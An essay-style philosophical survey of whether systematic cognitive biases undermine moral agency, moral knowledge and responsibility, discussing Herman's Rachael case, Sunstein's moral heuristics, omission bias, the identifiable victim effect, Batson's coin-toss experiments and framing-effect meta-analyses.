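# Moral Reasoning Under Systematic Irrationality: Whether Biased People Can Be Moral, and What Ethical AI Should Learn From Them

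## The question, and what bias and moral agency mean

Human judgement, including moral judgement, departs from the standards of good reasoning in predictable ways. The systematic study of these departures dates from the late 1960s and the 1970s, when the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began their experiments on how people estimate probabilities. Philosophers have since asked whether people who judge in biased ways can know what is right, whether they count as moral agents, and whether they deserve praise or blame for what they do. The answers also matter to engineers who build AI systems, because many such systems learn what to value from human judgements and may learn the errors too.

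In *Towards Enhancing Moral Agency through Subjective Moral Debiasing*, the philosopher Mark Herman describes a case that illustrates most of the difficulty. Rachael, who opposes racial discrimination, has to choose between two job applicants, Katie, who is white, and Shauntel, who is African-American. If she hadn't known their races, she would have hired Shauntel. But she does know, and she unconsciously associates African-Americans with negative traits. She goes with her gut and hires Katie.

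Does Rachael reason morally at all? She has a moral commitment, and presumably she could explain and defend it. Yet it made no difference to her choice, while an association she would disown did. Herman concludes that Rachael has made a moral error by her own standards, and that errors of this kind reduce a person's moral agency, which he takes to come in degrees. A harsher verdict is that if racial associations settle what she does in moral matters without her noticing, perhaps her thinking only resembles moral reasoning. Whether that verdict follows depends on what "bias" and "moral agency" mean, and people use both terms loosely.

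### Bias, and what resembles it

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard. Kelly (2022) defends an account of this kind in *Bias*. He means it to cover both a referee who favours one team and a loaded coin, which departs systematically from the behaviour of a fair one. Critics find the account too broad. A person who always makes the same mistake in long division departs systematically from the rules of arithmetic, but few people would call her biased. The review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives another example, a basketball referee who wrongly penalises the attacker whenever a defender steps sideways into the attacker's path, and does so equally often to both teams. The reviewer thinks this referee is systematically incompetent but not biased.

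The reviewer is probably right about ordinary usage. Kelly defends his concept by saying that he is sharpening it for theoretical work and can depart from the everyday meaning at the margins. For questions about moral agency, the wide concept is more useful, because the biases that psychologists list include many errors that favour nobody, such as overestimating the probability of plane crashes.

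Noise is random variation in judgement that has no preferred direction. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, give the example of two judges in the same courthouse who hand down different sentences for the same crime. The two kinds of error add up in a simple way, which Kahneman set out in an interview, Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*. Take the error in each judgement to be the judged value minus the correct one. Then, over any set of judgements:

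mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

Bias is the average error, and the variance is the square of the noise. Suppose an applicant deserves a score of 70, and five managers give scores of 60, 62, 64, 66 and 68. The average is 64, so the bias is −6 and its square is 36. The scores have a variance of 8 around their average. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, which is 44. If the same scatter were centred on 70, four of the five managers would still be wrong, but the applicant would have no reason to expect a low score rather than a high one.

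Kahneman also told Nesterak that people can recognise a bias in a single decision, as when a firm turns down a woman because she is a woman, whereas noise shows up only in statistics. Recognising bias in a single decision seems possible only where the cause is already known. Rachael's choice of Katie, taken alone, could be random variation in choosing between two close candidates. It counts as a bias because it results from a standing association that would influence other choices in the same direction.

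An unbiased person can still go wrong through ignorance. Worsnip's *Immorality and Irrationality* uses the familiar example of someone who eats fish with no way of knowing that it contains salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, but she isn't irrational. Rachael's case is different because she had extra information, the applicants' races, and it made her choice worse.

Weakness of will is acting against one's own better judgement. Sullivan-Bissett (2025), in *Irrationality*, gives the example of Fred, who leaves his umbrella at home although he knows that it will probably rain and that arriving wet could lose him a business deal. Rachael differs from Fred because she acts on her judgement, but that judgement is faulty. Sullivan-Bissett also describes Sue, who closely resembles Rachael. Sue is committed to racial justice but sees aggression in a Black man's behaviour that she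 would find neutral in a white man.

Limited capacity is harder to distinguish from bias, because it often produces bias. Nobody has the time or memory to weigh everything. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon therefore proposed replacing the all-calculating agent of economic theory with one whose rationality fits the information and computing power that organisms actually have. Bounded rationality, in this sense, is reasoning well with limited time, information and computing power. Much of it consists of using heuristics, which are simple methods of judging or choosing that ignore some of the available information. Psychologists have closely studied one called take-the-best. Someone using it to judge which of two cities is larger first checks the most reliable clue, such as whether each city has a professional football team. If only one city has a team, they choose that city and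 stop. Otherwise they go on to the next clue, and if no clue separates the cities, they choose at random.

Psychologists disagree about whether the errors that heuristics produce are faults. Herman (2019), in *Subjective Moral Biases & Fallacies*, follows Kahneman and Tversky in treating heuristics as efficient but flawed shortcuts that yield biases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* contrasts their tradition with Gerd Gigerenzer's school, which agrees that heuristics are biased but denies that this makes them irrational, since a bias that suits the environment can make a judgement more accurate. On either view, a person's limits lead to bias only when the shortcut they use errs in one direction. An employer with too many applications to read might draw lots among the qualified ones, which would produce noise but not bias.

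Rachael's shortcut was a feeling. Philosophers call a moral judgement that a person does not reach by conscious inference a moral intuition, and Rachael would have had one if it had simply struck her that giving Katie the job was fair. What Kahneman told Nesterak about gut feeling applies to such judgements too. He thinks the gut makes a coherent story out of an incoherent world, and people feel confident because the story is coherent. He advises people to use intuition, but only after they have looked at the parts of a problem separately. Conscious reasoning can be biased too. In the Wason selection task, participants work out deliberately which cards to turn over to test an "if … then" rule. Sullivan-Bissett reports that more than 90 per cent of them fail, most in the same few ways.

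### The need for a standard

An organisation can measure noise without knowing any right answers. It gives the same case to a group of interchangeable employees and measures how much their judgements vary, a procedure Kahneman calls a noise audit. Executives at one insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent, but the actual figure was closer to 55. Bias cannot be measured this way, because anyone who says that judgements are biased must specify the standard from which they systematically deviate.

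One candidate is consistency. In the best-known experiment of this kind, participants read a description of a woman called Linda, and 85 per cent judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This is a mistake whatever the facts about Linda, because two things together can never be more probable than one of them alone. A second candidate is accuracy, meaning how often judgements match the truth. A person can meet either standard without meeting the other, and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry adds that meeting one may get in the way of meeting the other. Accuracy also has to be specified further before it can serve as a test. Fewer than 3 per cent of credit-card transactions are fraudulent, so a method that declares every transaction legitimate is right more than 97 per cent of the time but catches no fraud.

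Herman uses a third standard, the agent's own ends. On this view, Rachael errs because her choice frustrates her aim of treating the races equally. She also fails the test of consistency, because she would rank the same two applicants differently depending on a fact she considers irrelevant. It is less clear whether she fails the test of accuracy, because Herman never stipulates that Shauntel was the better candidate.

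The standards differ further in the case of an employer who wants to favour white applicants and does so every time. He is consistent and serves his own ends, so his pattern is an error only by a standard of accuracy about morality itself, on which race is irrelevant to who should get a job. Herman limits his measure to how far people live up to their own morality, and he points out that using it doesn't commit anyone to the theory that each person's morality is true for that person.

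### Moral agency

Moral agency is the capacity to recognise moral reasons and act on them. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) divides it into four capacities and argues that none requires consciousness. A moral agent must be able to act on beliefs, desires and intentions. She must have moral concepts, such as wrongness; toddlers can act, but they lack these concepts and so are not moral agents. She must be able to respond to moral reasons, which roughly means noticing them and adjusting her conduct to them. She must also have some moral understanding, which means she can follow an explanation of why an act is wrong, give one in her own words, and apply it to a similar case.

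Rachael acts intentionally, has the concept of discrimination and can presumably explain why it is wrong. It is less clear whether she is responsive to moral reasons. Semler's distinction between having a capacity and exercising it matters here, because a person may be able to respond to moral reasons and still fail to do so on a given occasion.

Agency in this sense differs from moral knowledge, moral responsibility and moral worth, though they often accompany it. Moral knowledge requires getting a moral question right, and not by luck, but someone can be wrong about a great deal and still be a moral agent. Moral responsibility, in the sense used here, concerns whether it is fair to praise or blame someone for a particular act. A bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint is still a moral agent, though hardly to blame. Moral worth is the credit an agent deserves for a right act, and it depends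 on why she did it.

### The argument from bias

With these terms in place, the harsh verdict on Rachael becomes an argument about people in general:

1. Moral agency requires the capacity to recognise moral reasons and act on them.
2. In biased people, morally irrelevant factors systematically shape judgement.
3. Whoever judges in that way lacks the capacity to recognise moral reasons and act on them.
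4. So biased people are not moral agents.

An older question in moral philosophy is whether immorality is itself irrational. Kantians have tended to say yes and Humeans no. Worsnip holds that gross immorality (cases of blameless ignorance aside) is a failure to respond to one's reasons but need not involve incoherence. The argument from bias runs in the opposite direction, starting with irrationality and considering how much of morality is still possible.

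The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject one of them. The first premise mostly defines moral agency. The second is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it includes framing effects, in which people change their judgement when only the presentation of the facts changes. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which infers what people are able to do from a pattern in what they do. That inference is risky even outside ethics. Sullivan-Bissett reports that when researchers gave college students a version of the Wason task about the legal drinking age, three-quarters chose the right cards, far more than do so with the abstract version. People who systematically fail a task in one setting may be capable of the reasoning it requires in another. *The ant and the grasshopper* raises a similar doubt about belief, and disputes that biased thinking justifies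 excluding people with delusional or conspiracy beliefs as epistemic agents, meaning people who take part in giving and gaining knowledge.

The closest published argument to this one is in John Doris's book *Talking to Our Selves* (2015). Doris starts from experiments in which people seem to act on causes they would never offer as reasons. For instance, nobody would cite a nearby picture of eyes as their reason for contributing to the office coffee fund. According to the review of *Talking to Our Selves* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Doris calls such causes "defeaters" when they are decisive and the person would reject them as justifications, and he holds that there is no agency where there are defeaters. Rachael's racial association fits this description. Doris nevertheless avoids scepticism about agency. In his *Précis of Talking to Our Selves* (2016), he drops the requirement that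 responsible agents know accurately why they act, and argues that people manage to live by their values through conversation with one another.

May (2018), in *A Limited Skeptical Threat*, replies that Doris's case against ordinary agency is so wide-ranging that the science does not force anyone to accept it. At points Doris seems to need only the possibility that arbitrary influences lie behind any decision, and *A debunker's dilemma* gives the obvious reply that we can imagine that possibility without any experiments. There is also a gap between Doris's test and the argument from bias, because a defeater cancels agency only in a particular piece of behaviour. If the test is sound, Rachael did not exercise moral agency when she hired Katie, but it would take a further argument to show that she lacks moral agency altogether.

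Two weaker conclusions do not deny that Rachael is a moral agent, but each needs a premise that the argument above lacks. One is that biased people lack moral knowledge. This requires a premise about knowledge, such as that nobody knows a moral claim if irrelevant factors determined whether she would believe it. That premise applies only to judgements that a bias affects, so Rachael may well know that discrimination is wrong without knowing that she has just discriminated. The conclusion extends to moral knowledge in general only if bias affects nearly all moral judgements. Liberti (2025), in *On the Relation between Epistemic Progress and Moral Progress*, discusses a similarly broad claim, which she draws from work by Klenk and Sauer, that people lack the cognitive control that accurate moral judgement requires. If moral progress depends on more accurate judgements, this claim implies that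 moral progress is impossible, which Liberti treats as a problem for theories of moral progress.

The other modest conclusion is that biased people deserve no praise or blame for what they do under the influence of a bias. The missing premise here concerns control or freedom. Gurrola holds that people act freely when, and only when, they act in accordance with beliefs and desires they endorse on reflection, and on that view Rachael's choice was not free. To excuse her, we would have to add that people deserve blame only for what they do freely. Even then she might deserve blame, since Gurrola also thinks that people can take steps to regain the freedom they lose to bias, and Rachael took none.

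The three conclusions are also related in different ways. *The 'intelligent' Capacitarian approach to responsible agency* presents a standard view on which people are fit to be held responsible to the extent that they have the capacity to understand moral reasons and be moved by them. If that view is right and Rachael is not a moral agent, it is unfair to blame her for anything. But she could be blameless for this one decision and still be a moral agent. Moral knowledge is more independent of agency, because a person could know what she ought to do and be unable to bring herself to do it. Proving that biased people are not moral agents would therefore not by itself show that they are ignorant of right and wrong.

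## When a pattern in moral judgement counts as a bias

According to the second premise of the argument from bias, morally irrelevant factors systematically shape people's judgement. Psychologists can test which factors shape a judgement, but no experiment can show that a factor is morally irrelevant, and people often disagree about that. Anyone who understands probability will accept, on reflection, that Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, but there is no such agreement about whether killing someone is worse than letting him die.

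### Sunstein's moral heuristics

Sunstein (2005), a legal scholar, extended Kahneman and Tversky's work on heuristics to ethics. He argues that much of everyday morality consists of simple rules that work well in ordinary cases, and that people make moral errors when they apply a rule where the reasons for it no longer hold. Lying is wrong, for example, but probably not when it would save a life. The rule still feels obvious in such cases, so anyone who makes an exception looks callous.

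One of Sunstein's examples comes from an experiment by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff. Participants chose between two equally priced cars. In a serious accident, the driver of the first car had a 2 per cent chance of dying. The driver of the second had a 1 per cent chance of dying from the crash, plus a 0.01 per cent chance of being killed by the air bag itself. Over two-thirds chose the first car, although its driver was almost twice as likely to die. When the choice was simply between a 2 per cent risk and a 1.01 per cent risk, people preferred the lower one. Sunstein thinks that the participants were following a rule against rewarding betrayals of trust. That rule makes sense for babysitters and security guards but not for air bags, which can't betray anyone.

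Another example is emissions trading, in which governments give polluters licences they can sell to one another. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects that this removes the stigma from polluting. Sunstein replies that Sandel has overextended a good rule against letting people do wrong for a fee. The rule fits assault, because there should be none at all. But some pollution comes from things worth having, such as cars, so it is not wrong in itself.

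In both examples, calling the judgement a misfire assumes an answer to a moral question. Koehler and Gershoff, who ran the air-bag experiment, deny that their participants clearly made a mistake. A safety device that kills the people it should protect may destroy their families' trust in manufacturers and regulators, and it may be reasonable to accept some extra risk to avoid that. In the emissions-trading example, Sandel and Sunstein disagree about whether pollution deserves a stigma, and the psychology of heuristics doesn't settle that question.

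Sunstein saw the difficulty and tried to rely on a principle that nearly everyone could accept. He called it weak consequentialism, the view that, other things being equal, the social consequences of laws matter to what the law should be. Matthew Adler, another legal scholar, pointed out that this could mean only that consequences count for something. A person could then accept the principle, give priority to other considerations, and make no mistake in any of Sunstein's main examples. The principle could also mean that consequences are often important enough to override other considerations. On that reading the examples do involve mistakes, but many people reject the principle.

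Adler thought that Sunstein should defend a controversial theory. The psychologist Jonathan Baron agreed and recommended utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever produces the most good overall. He thought a standard drawn from people's intuitions would be useless for criticising those intuitions. His position is consistent, but it makes every finding of bias depend on the truth of utilitarianism. In his reply, Sunstein maintained that we can identify moral errors without endorsing any contentious moral view.

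He is right about some errors, and two other commentators, the psychologists David Pizarro and Eric Uhlmann, suggested a way to find them. They count a moral judgement as an error if it depends on a factor that the judge herself considers irrelevant. They cite a study in which conservative and liberal managers judged an employee who had failed to post a package on time. Both groups were harsher when the delay had severe consequences. The researchers then asked the managers how they would have reacted if the consequences had been mild. The liberals reduced the punishment, while the conservatives considered it quite appropriate to punish according to results. So only the liberals had made an error by their own standards.

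A pattern of judgement is an uncontested bias if it is an error by the judge's own standards, and a contested bias if it is an error only under a moral theory the judge could reasonably reject. Four well-known patterns show why this distinction matters.

### Acts and omissions

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal or greater harm allowed by doing nothing. In an experiment published in 1990, Ilana Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine a disease that kills 10 of every 10,000 unvaccinated children. A vaccine would prevent the disease but kill some children. Participants stated the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still have a child vaccinated. Anyone who cares only about the child's chance of survival should accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. Many participants set their limit well below that.

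The finding has not held up well as a claim about vaccination. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued in 2003 that asking people to fill in a number had confused them and produced extreme answers. When Connolly and Reb offered a simple choice between equal risks, a clear majority chose to vaccinate. Respondents seemed to be trying to avoid the outcome they expected to regret more, which for most was a death from the disease.

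The evidence is better for moral judgements about other people. In one study, participants read about John, a tennis player who knows that his next opponent is allergic to a certain food. A majority thought it more immoral for John to recommend the food than to keep quiet while the opponent ordered it. In a 2021 meta-analysis of 21 samples, Siu Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman found an average difference between acts and omissions of a little under half a standard deviation. The difference was larger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. They also found some signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. The difference may not be universal, since participants in a rural Mayan community did not judge harmful acts to be worse than harmful omissions.

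These judgements are supposed to violate the standard that only outcomes matter, or only outcomes and intentions. Deontologists reject that standard because they hold that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the better outcome. Many of them also think that the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to prevent harm. Sunstein suspects that the distinction between acts and omissions is a heuristic. Murderers usually want their victims dead and usually succeed, while people who fail to rescue someone need not want him dead, so acts tend to be worse than omissions for reasons other than the distinction itself. The tennis case supports him somewhat, because John wants to harm his opponent in both versions. But a deontologist can say that John wrongs his opponent more seriously by giving him the bad advice.

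Many people also appear to distinguish acts from omissions deliberately. Ritov reports that people who treat the protection of species as an absolute value may refuse to cause the extinction of one species to save five, even when the consequences are fully spelled out. Baron adds that experimenters often present the act and the omission side by side, so participants can notice that they are treating the two differently. People who notice this and stand by their answer are not making an error by their own standards, so for them omission bias is a contested bias.

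Deontology doesn't necessarily justify every judgement of this kind. A common reason for the strict duty not to harm is that nobody may sacrifice one person to benefit others. In Ritov and Baron's experiment, the vaccine puts at risk the same child it protects. A parent who refuses the safer option therefore needs another reason, and without one she may be misapplying her own principle.

### The number of victims and their identity

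People also respond weakly to the number of lives at stake. In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, participants said how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a grant of 10 million dollars. The median answer was 9,000 lives when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were. By these medians, an institute that saved 10,000 lives would deserve the grant in the first case but not in the second. The median answer in the second case was a larger number of lives but a smaller share of those at risk, about 34 per cent rather than 60 per cent.

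The standard is that saving more lives is better, other things being equal. The philosopher John Taurek rejected it in 1977, arguing that if a drug could save either one person or five others, the numbers alone would give no reason to save the five, and he would toss a coin. His view doesn't help Fetherstonhaugh's participants, since they did think that numbers mattered. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, observe that ten deaths in a community of 200 cause great concern, while ten deaths among many millions seem insignificant. A better defence of the participants is that the small community might suffer a further loss, because it might not survive as a community. But that has no obvious bearing on a research grant. Participants who accept that a life is worth the same in a large group as in a small one have contradicted themselves, and their pattern of judgement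 is an uncontested bias.

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more help to a particular person than to unidentified or "statistical" victims. When a child known as Baby Jessica fell into a well in Texas in 1987, the public sent more than $700,000. Small and colleagues offer two explanations. An identified victim arouses more sympathy, and she is also the only member of her group, so helping her solves the whole problem. *Sympathy and callousness* therefore compares identified victims with unidentified ones and, at the same time, one victim with many. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect* separates the two comparisons and calls the contrast between one person and a group "singularity".

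In their first experiment, Small and colleagues paid 121 people on a university campus five dollars each to complete an unrelated survey, then invited them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some participants saw a picture and a short description of a little girl, while others read facts about starvation in Africa. Half of each group first read a brief lesson explaining that people typically react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics.

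| Average donation | Little girl | Statistical victims |
|---|---|---|
| Without the lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| With the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but only by making them less generous to the girl. Small and colleagues raise the possibility that participants took it as a hint that they were about to give too much, and tried to test this in a second study. The bias, they write, is "simply that people care inconsistently". Since no amount is the correct one to give, they don't claim that people give too much to identified victims or too little to statistical ones.

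Even this modest claim assumes that the two cases are morally alike. Barbara Fried, a legal scholar who commented on Sunstein's article, doubted this. She cited the philosopher Allan Gibbard's suggestion that it may be dehumanising to stand by while someone we could try to save dies, even if spending the same money on prevention would save more lives. Someone who believes in a special duty of rescue can consistently spend more on Baby Jessica than on road safety. This defence is harder to apply to a donation to Save the Children. The letter told all participants that their money would go towards relieving the food crisis in Southern Africa and Ethiopia, so nobody was rescuing the girl in the picture specifically.

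The identifiable victim effect is now in doubt. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found that it was very small on average, with a correlation of about 0.05. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) repeated the experiment by Small and colleagues and found no support for the effect. FORRT, a network for reproducible research, lists this as a failed replication in its atlas, under *Sympathy and callousness*. In the original experiment, identifiability accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in donations that the other factors left unexplained. In the replication, the estimate was 0.0 per cent, with an upper limit of 0.3 per cent. The replication used hypothetical donations, whereas the original used real money, so it does not rule out an effect on actual giving. Maier and colleagues suggest that insensitivity to the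 number of victims describes their results better, since people gave about the same to one child as to millions.

### Judging in one's own favour

The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues studied self-serving moral judgement in experiments that began in the 1990s. Each participant assigned two tasks, one to herself and one to another participant she would never meet. One task offered the chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull and offered nothing. Between 70 and 80 per cent of participants gave themselves the better task, although fewer than one in ten said afterwards that this was the most moral way to decide.

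In some versions, the experimenters provided a coin and mentioned that most people thought tossing it was the fairest method. About half the participants tossed it, and roughly nine in ten of those who did ended up with the better task. The chance of winning at least nine of ten fair tosses is about 1 per cent, so many participants must have ignored or reinterpreted the result. Those who tossed the coin nevertheless rated their decision as more moral than the other participants rated theirs. Labelling the sides of the coin to prevent confusion about the result made little difference. But when participants tossed the coin while facing a mirror, only about half got the better task.

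Here the participants set the standard themselves. They chose a fair procedure, did not follow it, and still gave themselves credit for fairness. An ethical egoist, who thinks that everyone should pursue their own interests, would reject this standard, and she would make no error by her own standard if she openly took the better task. But she would have no reason to toss the coin. Self-serving judgement is therefore the clearest case of an uncontested bias among the four.

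Research on "bounded ethicality", a term Dolly Chugh, Max Bazerman and Mahzarin Banaji introduced in 2005, extends the point to the ordinary mental processes that lead people to act against their own ethical standards without noticing. Some well-known results from this area have been discredited. A 2012 paper reported that people are more honest on a form if they sign it at the top instead of the bottom. In 2020 the original team and others published several failed attempts to repeat the result, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after evidence emerged that some of the data had been fabricated. The paper tested a proposed remedy for self-serving dishonesty, so its failure does not affect Batson's findings.

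### What an experiment can show

A pattern in moral judgement is an uncontested bias only if it exists and violates a standard that the judge accepts. Several studies reported that disgust from an unrelated source, such as a bad smell in the room, makes moral judgements harsher. This would be an obvious error, since hardly anyone thinks that a smell makes a stranger's conduct worse. But when Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the published and unpublished evidence in 2015, they found an average effect of only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and it disappeared once they corrected for publication bias. Other findings in moral psychology are more reliable. Tierney, Schweinsberg and colleagues (2016), in *Data from a pre-publication independent replication initiative examining ten moral judgement effects*, describe how 25 research groups retested ten findings from one laboratory.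 Six held up by every criterion and two failed entirely.

Finding out which standards a person accepts is also difficult. The obvious method is to show her both cases together and ask whether she wants to change her answer, but she may refuse out of stubbornness. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has interviewed several hundred people about harmless violations of taboos, such as safe and consensual sex between an adult brother and sister. He reports that he has never seen anyone conclude that their gut feeling was mistaken. They kept looking for reasons after he had ruled out the usual ones. Standing by a judgement is better evidence of a principle when the person can say what distinguishes the two cases and will apply that distinction elsewhere. Many people who defend a moral difference between acts and omissions can do this.

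A contested bias can still be harmful, and some views about it can be better than others. The employer who wants to favour white applicants is wrong even though he meets his own standards, but showing that he is wrong takes a moral argument. Rachael's bias is uncontested because she rejects race as a reason for hiring.

The argument from bias can therefore draw on much less evidence than the usual lists of biases suggest. Anyone who cites omission bias to support its second premise must first argue that the difference between acts and omissions is morally irrelevant, which a deontologist will not grant. Citing Batson's coin-tossers requires no such argument, but their behaviour is hard to reconcile with the third premise, that people who judge in this way lack the capacity to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Most of them could say what fairness required, and they did it when they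 had a mirror in front of them.

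## Whether framing effects make moral judgements unreliable

Framing effects are the strongest evidence that irrelevant factors shape moral judgement. A deontologist can defend the distinction between acts and omissions, but no serious moral theory implies that rewording a policy makes it better or worse. If a person would call an act right under one description and wrong under a morally equivalent one, at least one of her verdicts is false. This is so whatever moral theory is true, even if nobody knows which verdict is false.

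### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman published the standard example of a framing effect in 1981. They asked participants to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between programmes A and B, and another between C and D.

| Wording | Sure option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | A: 200 people live | B: a one-third chance of saving all 600, otherwise nobody |
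| Deaths | C: 400 people die | D: a one-third chance that nobody dies, otherwise all 600 do |

A and C are the same programme, because if 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die. B and D are also the same. The sure and risky options have the same expected result too, since a one-third chance of saving 600 people saves 200 on average. Yet 72 per cent of participants chose the sure option when the wording mentioned lives saved, and only 22 per cent did when it mentioned deaths. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) call this valence framing, because one description gives the good side of an outcome and the other the bad side.

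One weakness of the disease problem as evidence about moral judgement is that participants say which programme they favour, not which one would be wrong. Someone who considered both programmes acceptable could choose A under one wording and D under the other without contradicting herself. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, leaves the problem out of her survey of framing studies because choosing an option differs from evaluating it morally. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, treat the choice as a moral judgement because other people's lives depend on it. Indifference can't fully explain the effect, because people who were merely indifferent would have no reason to prefer the sure option under one wording and the risky option under the other.

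### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has used framing effects to attack moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in holding some moral beliefs without inferring them from other beliefs. Intuitionists disagree about the source of this justification. For Russ Shafer-Landau, it is enough that a reliable process produced the belief, while Robert Audi requires a certain kind of reflection. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument, which Demaree-Cotton sets out in five steps, applies to both views:

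1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where those intuitions are unreliable, and they ought to know this, then the intuitions are not justified without support from inference.
2. If framing affects moral intuitions, they are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Framing affects moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that it does.
5. So moral intuitions in those circumstances are not justified without support from inference.

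A person may still be able to give an argument for what she intuitively believes, so the conclusion doesn't amount to general scepticism. But many people can't give one for their everyday moral beliefs, and those who can will usually rely on a further moral premise, which may itself rest on an intuition.

Demaree-Cotton grants the first premise for the sake of argument and objects to the second. Eyesight is sometimes wrong, but few people conclude that we are never justified in believing what we see. A frame that changed one verdict in ten thousand would hardly matter either. She therefore proposes that moral intuitions are unreliable only where a frame is sufficiently likely to determine them. A frame determines an intuition if the person would have formed an inconsistent belief had only the frame been different. The third premise must change accordingly, so Sinnott-Armstrong has to show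 that frames are sufficiently likely to determine moral intuitions in many circumstances. He doesn't commit to an exact threshold, but he thinks a belief is unjustified if the believer should give it a 45 per cent chance of being false.

### How many verdicts depend on the frame

Demaree-Cotton estimates this likelihood by subtraction. Her main example is a 1996 experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron. In its story, Nick is selling his 1984 Mazda, which has done 40,000 miles. He knows that a third of 1984 Mazdas of this model break down at 50,000 miles. When Kathy asks him which year had the defect, he says 1983, and she buys the car. Participants rated how immoral Nick's answer was in three versions of the story, in which he and Kathy were strangers, acquaintances or friends. Half read the versions in that order and half in reverse.

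When the strangers came first, 88 per cent of participants rated the lie as worse between friends than between strangers. When the friends came first, only 66 per cent did. The gap is 22 percentage points, so Demaree-Cotton concludes that there is a 22 per cent chance that the order determined a given participant's verdict. She did the same calculation for other published studies, most of them about the order of cases. Among the thirty statistically significant effects she found, the gaps ranged from 4 to 40 points and averaged about 20. By her estimate, the frame determines roughly one verdict in five, well below Sinnott-Armstrong's 45 per cent.

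McDonald and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, object that the gap between two groups is not the probability that a frame determines an individual's verdict. Each participant in the Mazda study saw only one order, so nobody knows what they would have said after the other. Some people might have moved against the general trend, and they would cancel out others who moved with it in the totals. The table shows two ways of dividing up 100 people that both produce exactly the 88 and 66 per cent that Haidt and Baron observed.

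| What a person would say | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Worse between friends, in either order | 66 | 54 |
| Not worse between friends, in either order | 12 | 0 |
| Worse only if the strangers come first | 22 | 34 |
| Worse only if the friends come first | 0 | 12 |
| Total whose verdict depends on the order | 22 | 46 |

In general, if a proportion *p* of people give a verdict under one frame and a proportion *q* give it under the other, the share whose verdict depends on the frame lies between these limits:

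smallest share = |*p* − *q*|

largest share = min(*p*, 1 − *q*) + min(1 − *p*, *q*)

The 22 per cent is therefore a minimum, and the true figure could be as high as 46 per cent. The range for the disease problem is even wider, from 50 to 94 per cent.

The upper limits are only the highest figures the published totals allow. To reach 46 per cent in the Mazda study, 12 per cent of people would have to respond to the order in the opposite way from the majority. A few people might, because someone who reads about the strangers first and gives Nick the maximum rating can't rate him more harshly when he lies to a friend, although she might have distinguished the two cases if she had started with the friends. But nothing in the study suggests that this is common. If anyone does respond this way, Demaree-Cotton's figure is too low, and we can't tell from the published totals by how much.

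Even 46 per cent would not by itself take these verdicts past Sinnott-Armstrong's threshold, because his threshold concerns the chance that a belief is false. Someone whose verdict depends on the order is right after one order and wrong after the other. If both orders are equally common, between 11 and 23 per cent of all verdicts are wrong for this reason. But Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, points out that Demaree-Cotton's figures measure consistency, and people can be consistently mistaken. Across both orders, about 77 per cent of Haidt and Baron's participants considered it worse to lie to a friend, and 23 per cent did not. So either 23 or 77 per cent of the verdicts were false, depending on whether lying to a friend is in fact worse, which the experiment could not determine.

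Giving everyone both frames is a better way to count the people who change their minds. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of moral framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. They conclude that their results strengthen the case that some moral judgements are unreliable. This is a narrower claim than saying that moral intuitions are unreliable in general.

This design has its own problem, because a participant who recognises the second version may adjust her answer to fit the first. Seeing both cases together may also change the judgement the experimenter wants to measure. Sager's *Moral preference reversals* describes six studies in which a total of 719 participants judged pairs of acts that each killed one person to save others. When participants judged the acts separately, they rated it worse to kill someone directly and save many people than to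 kill someone indirectly and save a few. When they judged the same acts side by side, the ranking reversed.

### The average size of the effect

McDonald and colleagues also carried out the largest review of valence framing in moral judgement, combining 109 articles that reported 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. In studies that gave each group a different frame, the average effect was half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). The effect was slightly larger for the original disease problem than for other scenarios (0.55 against 0.46). It did not differ significantly between students and other participants, or between scenarios that put lives at risk and those that did not.

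The published studies probably exaggerate framing effects. Small studies with weak results were scarcer than expected, and more results lay close to the threshold for statistical significance than chance would be likely to produce. McDonald and colleagues applied a standard correction that adds hypothetical missing studies until the pattern of results is symmetrical. It added 93 studies and reduced the average effect to 0.22.

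These effect sizes are easier to interpret as percentages. Suppose people's leanings follow a bell curve, and the two frames push the average equally far to either side of indifference. The uncorrected effect of 0.50 then means that about 60 per cent of people approve of an option under one frame and 40 per cent under the other. For the corrected effect of 0.22, the figures are about 54 and 46 per cent. On this rough conversion, the uncorrected gap is about 20 points, the same as Demaree-Cotton's average, and the corrected gap is less than half that.

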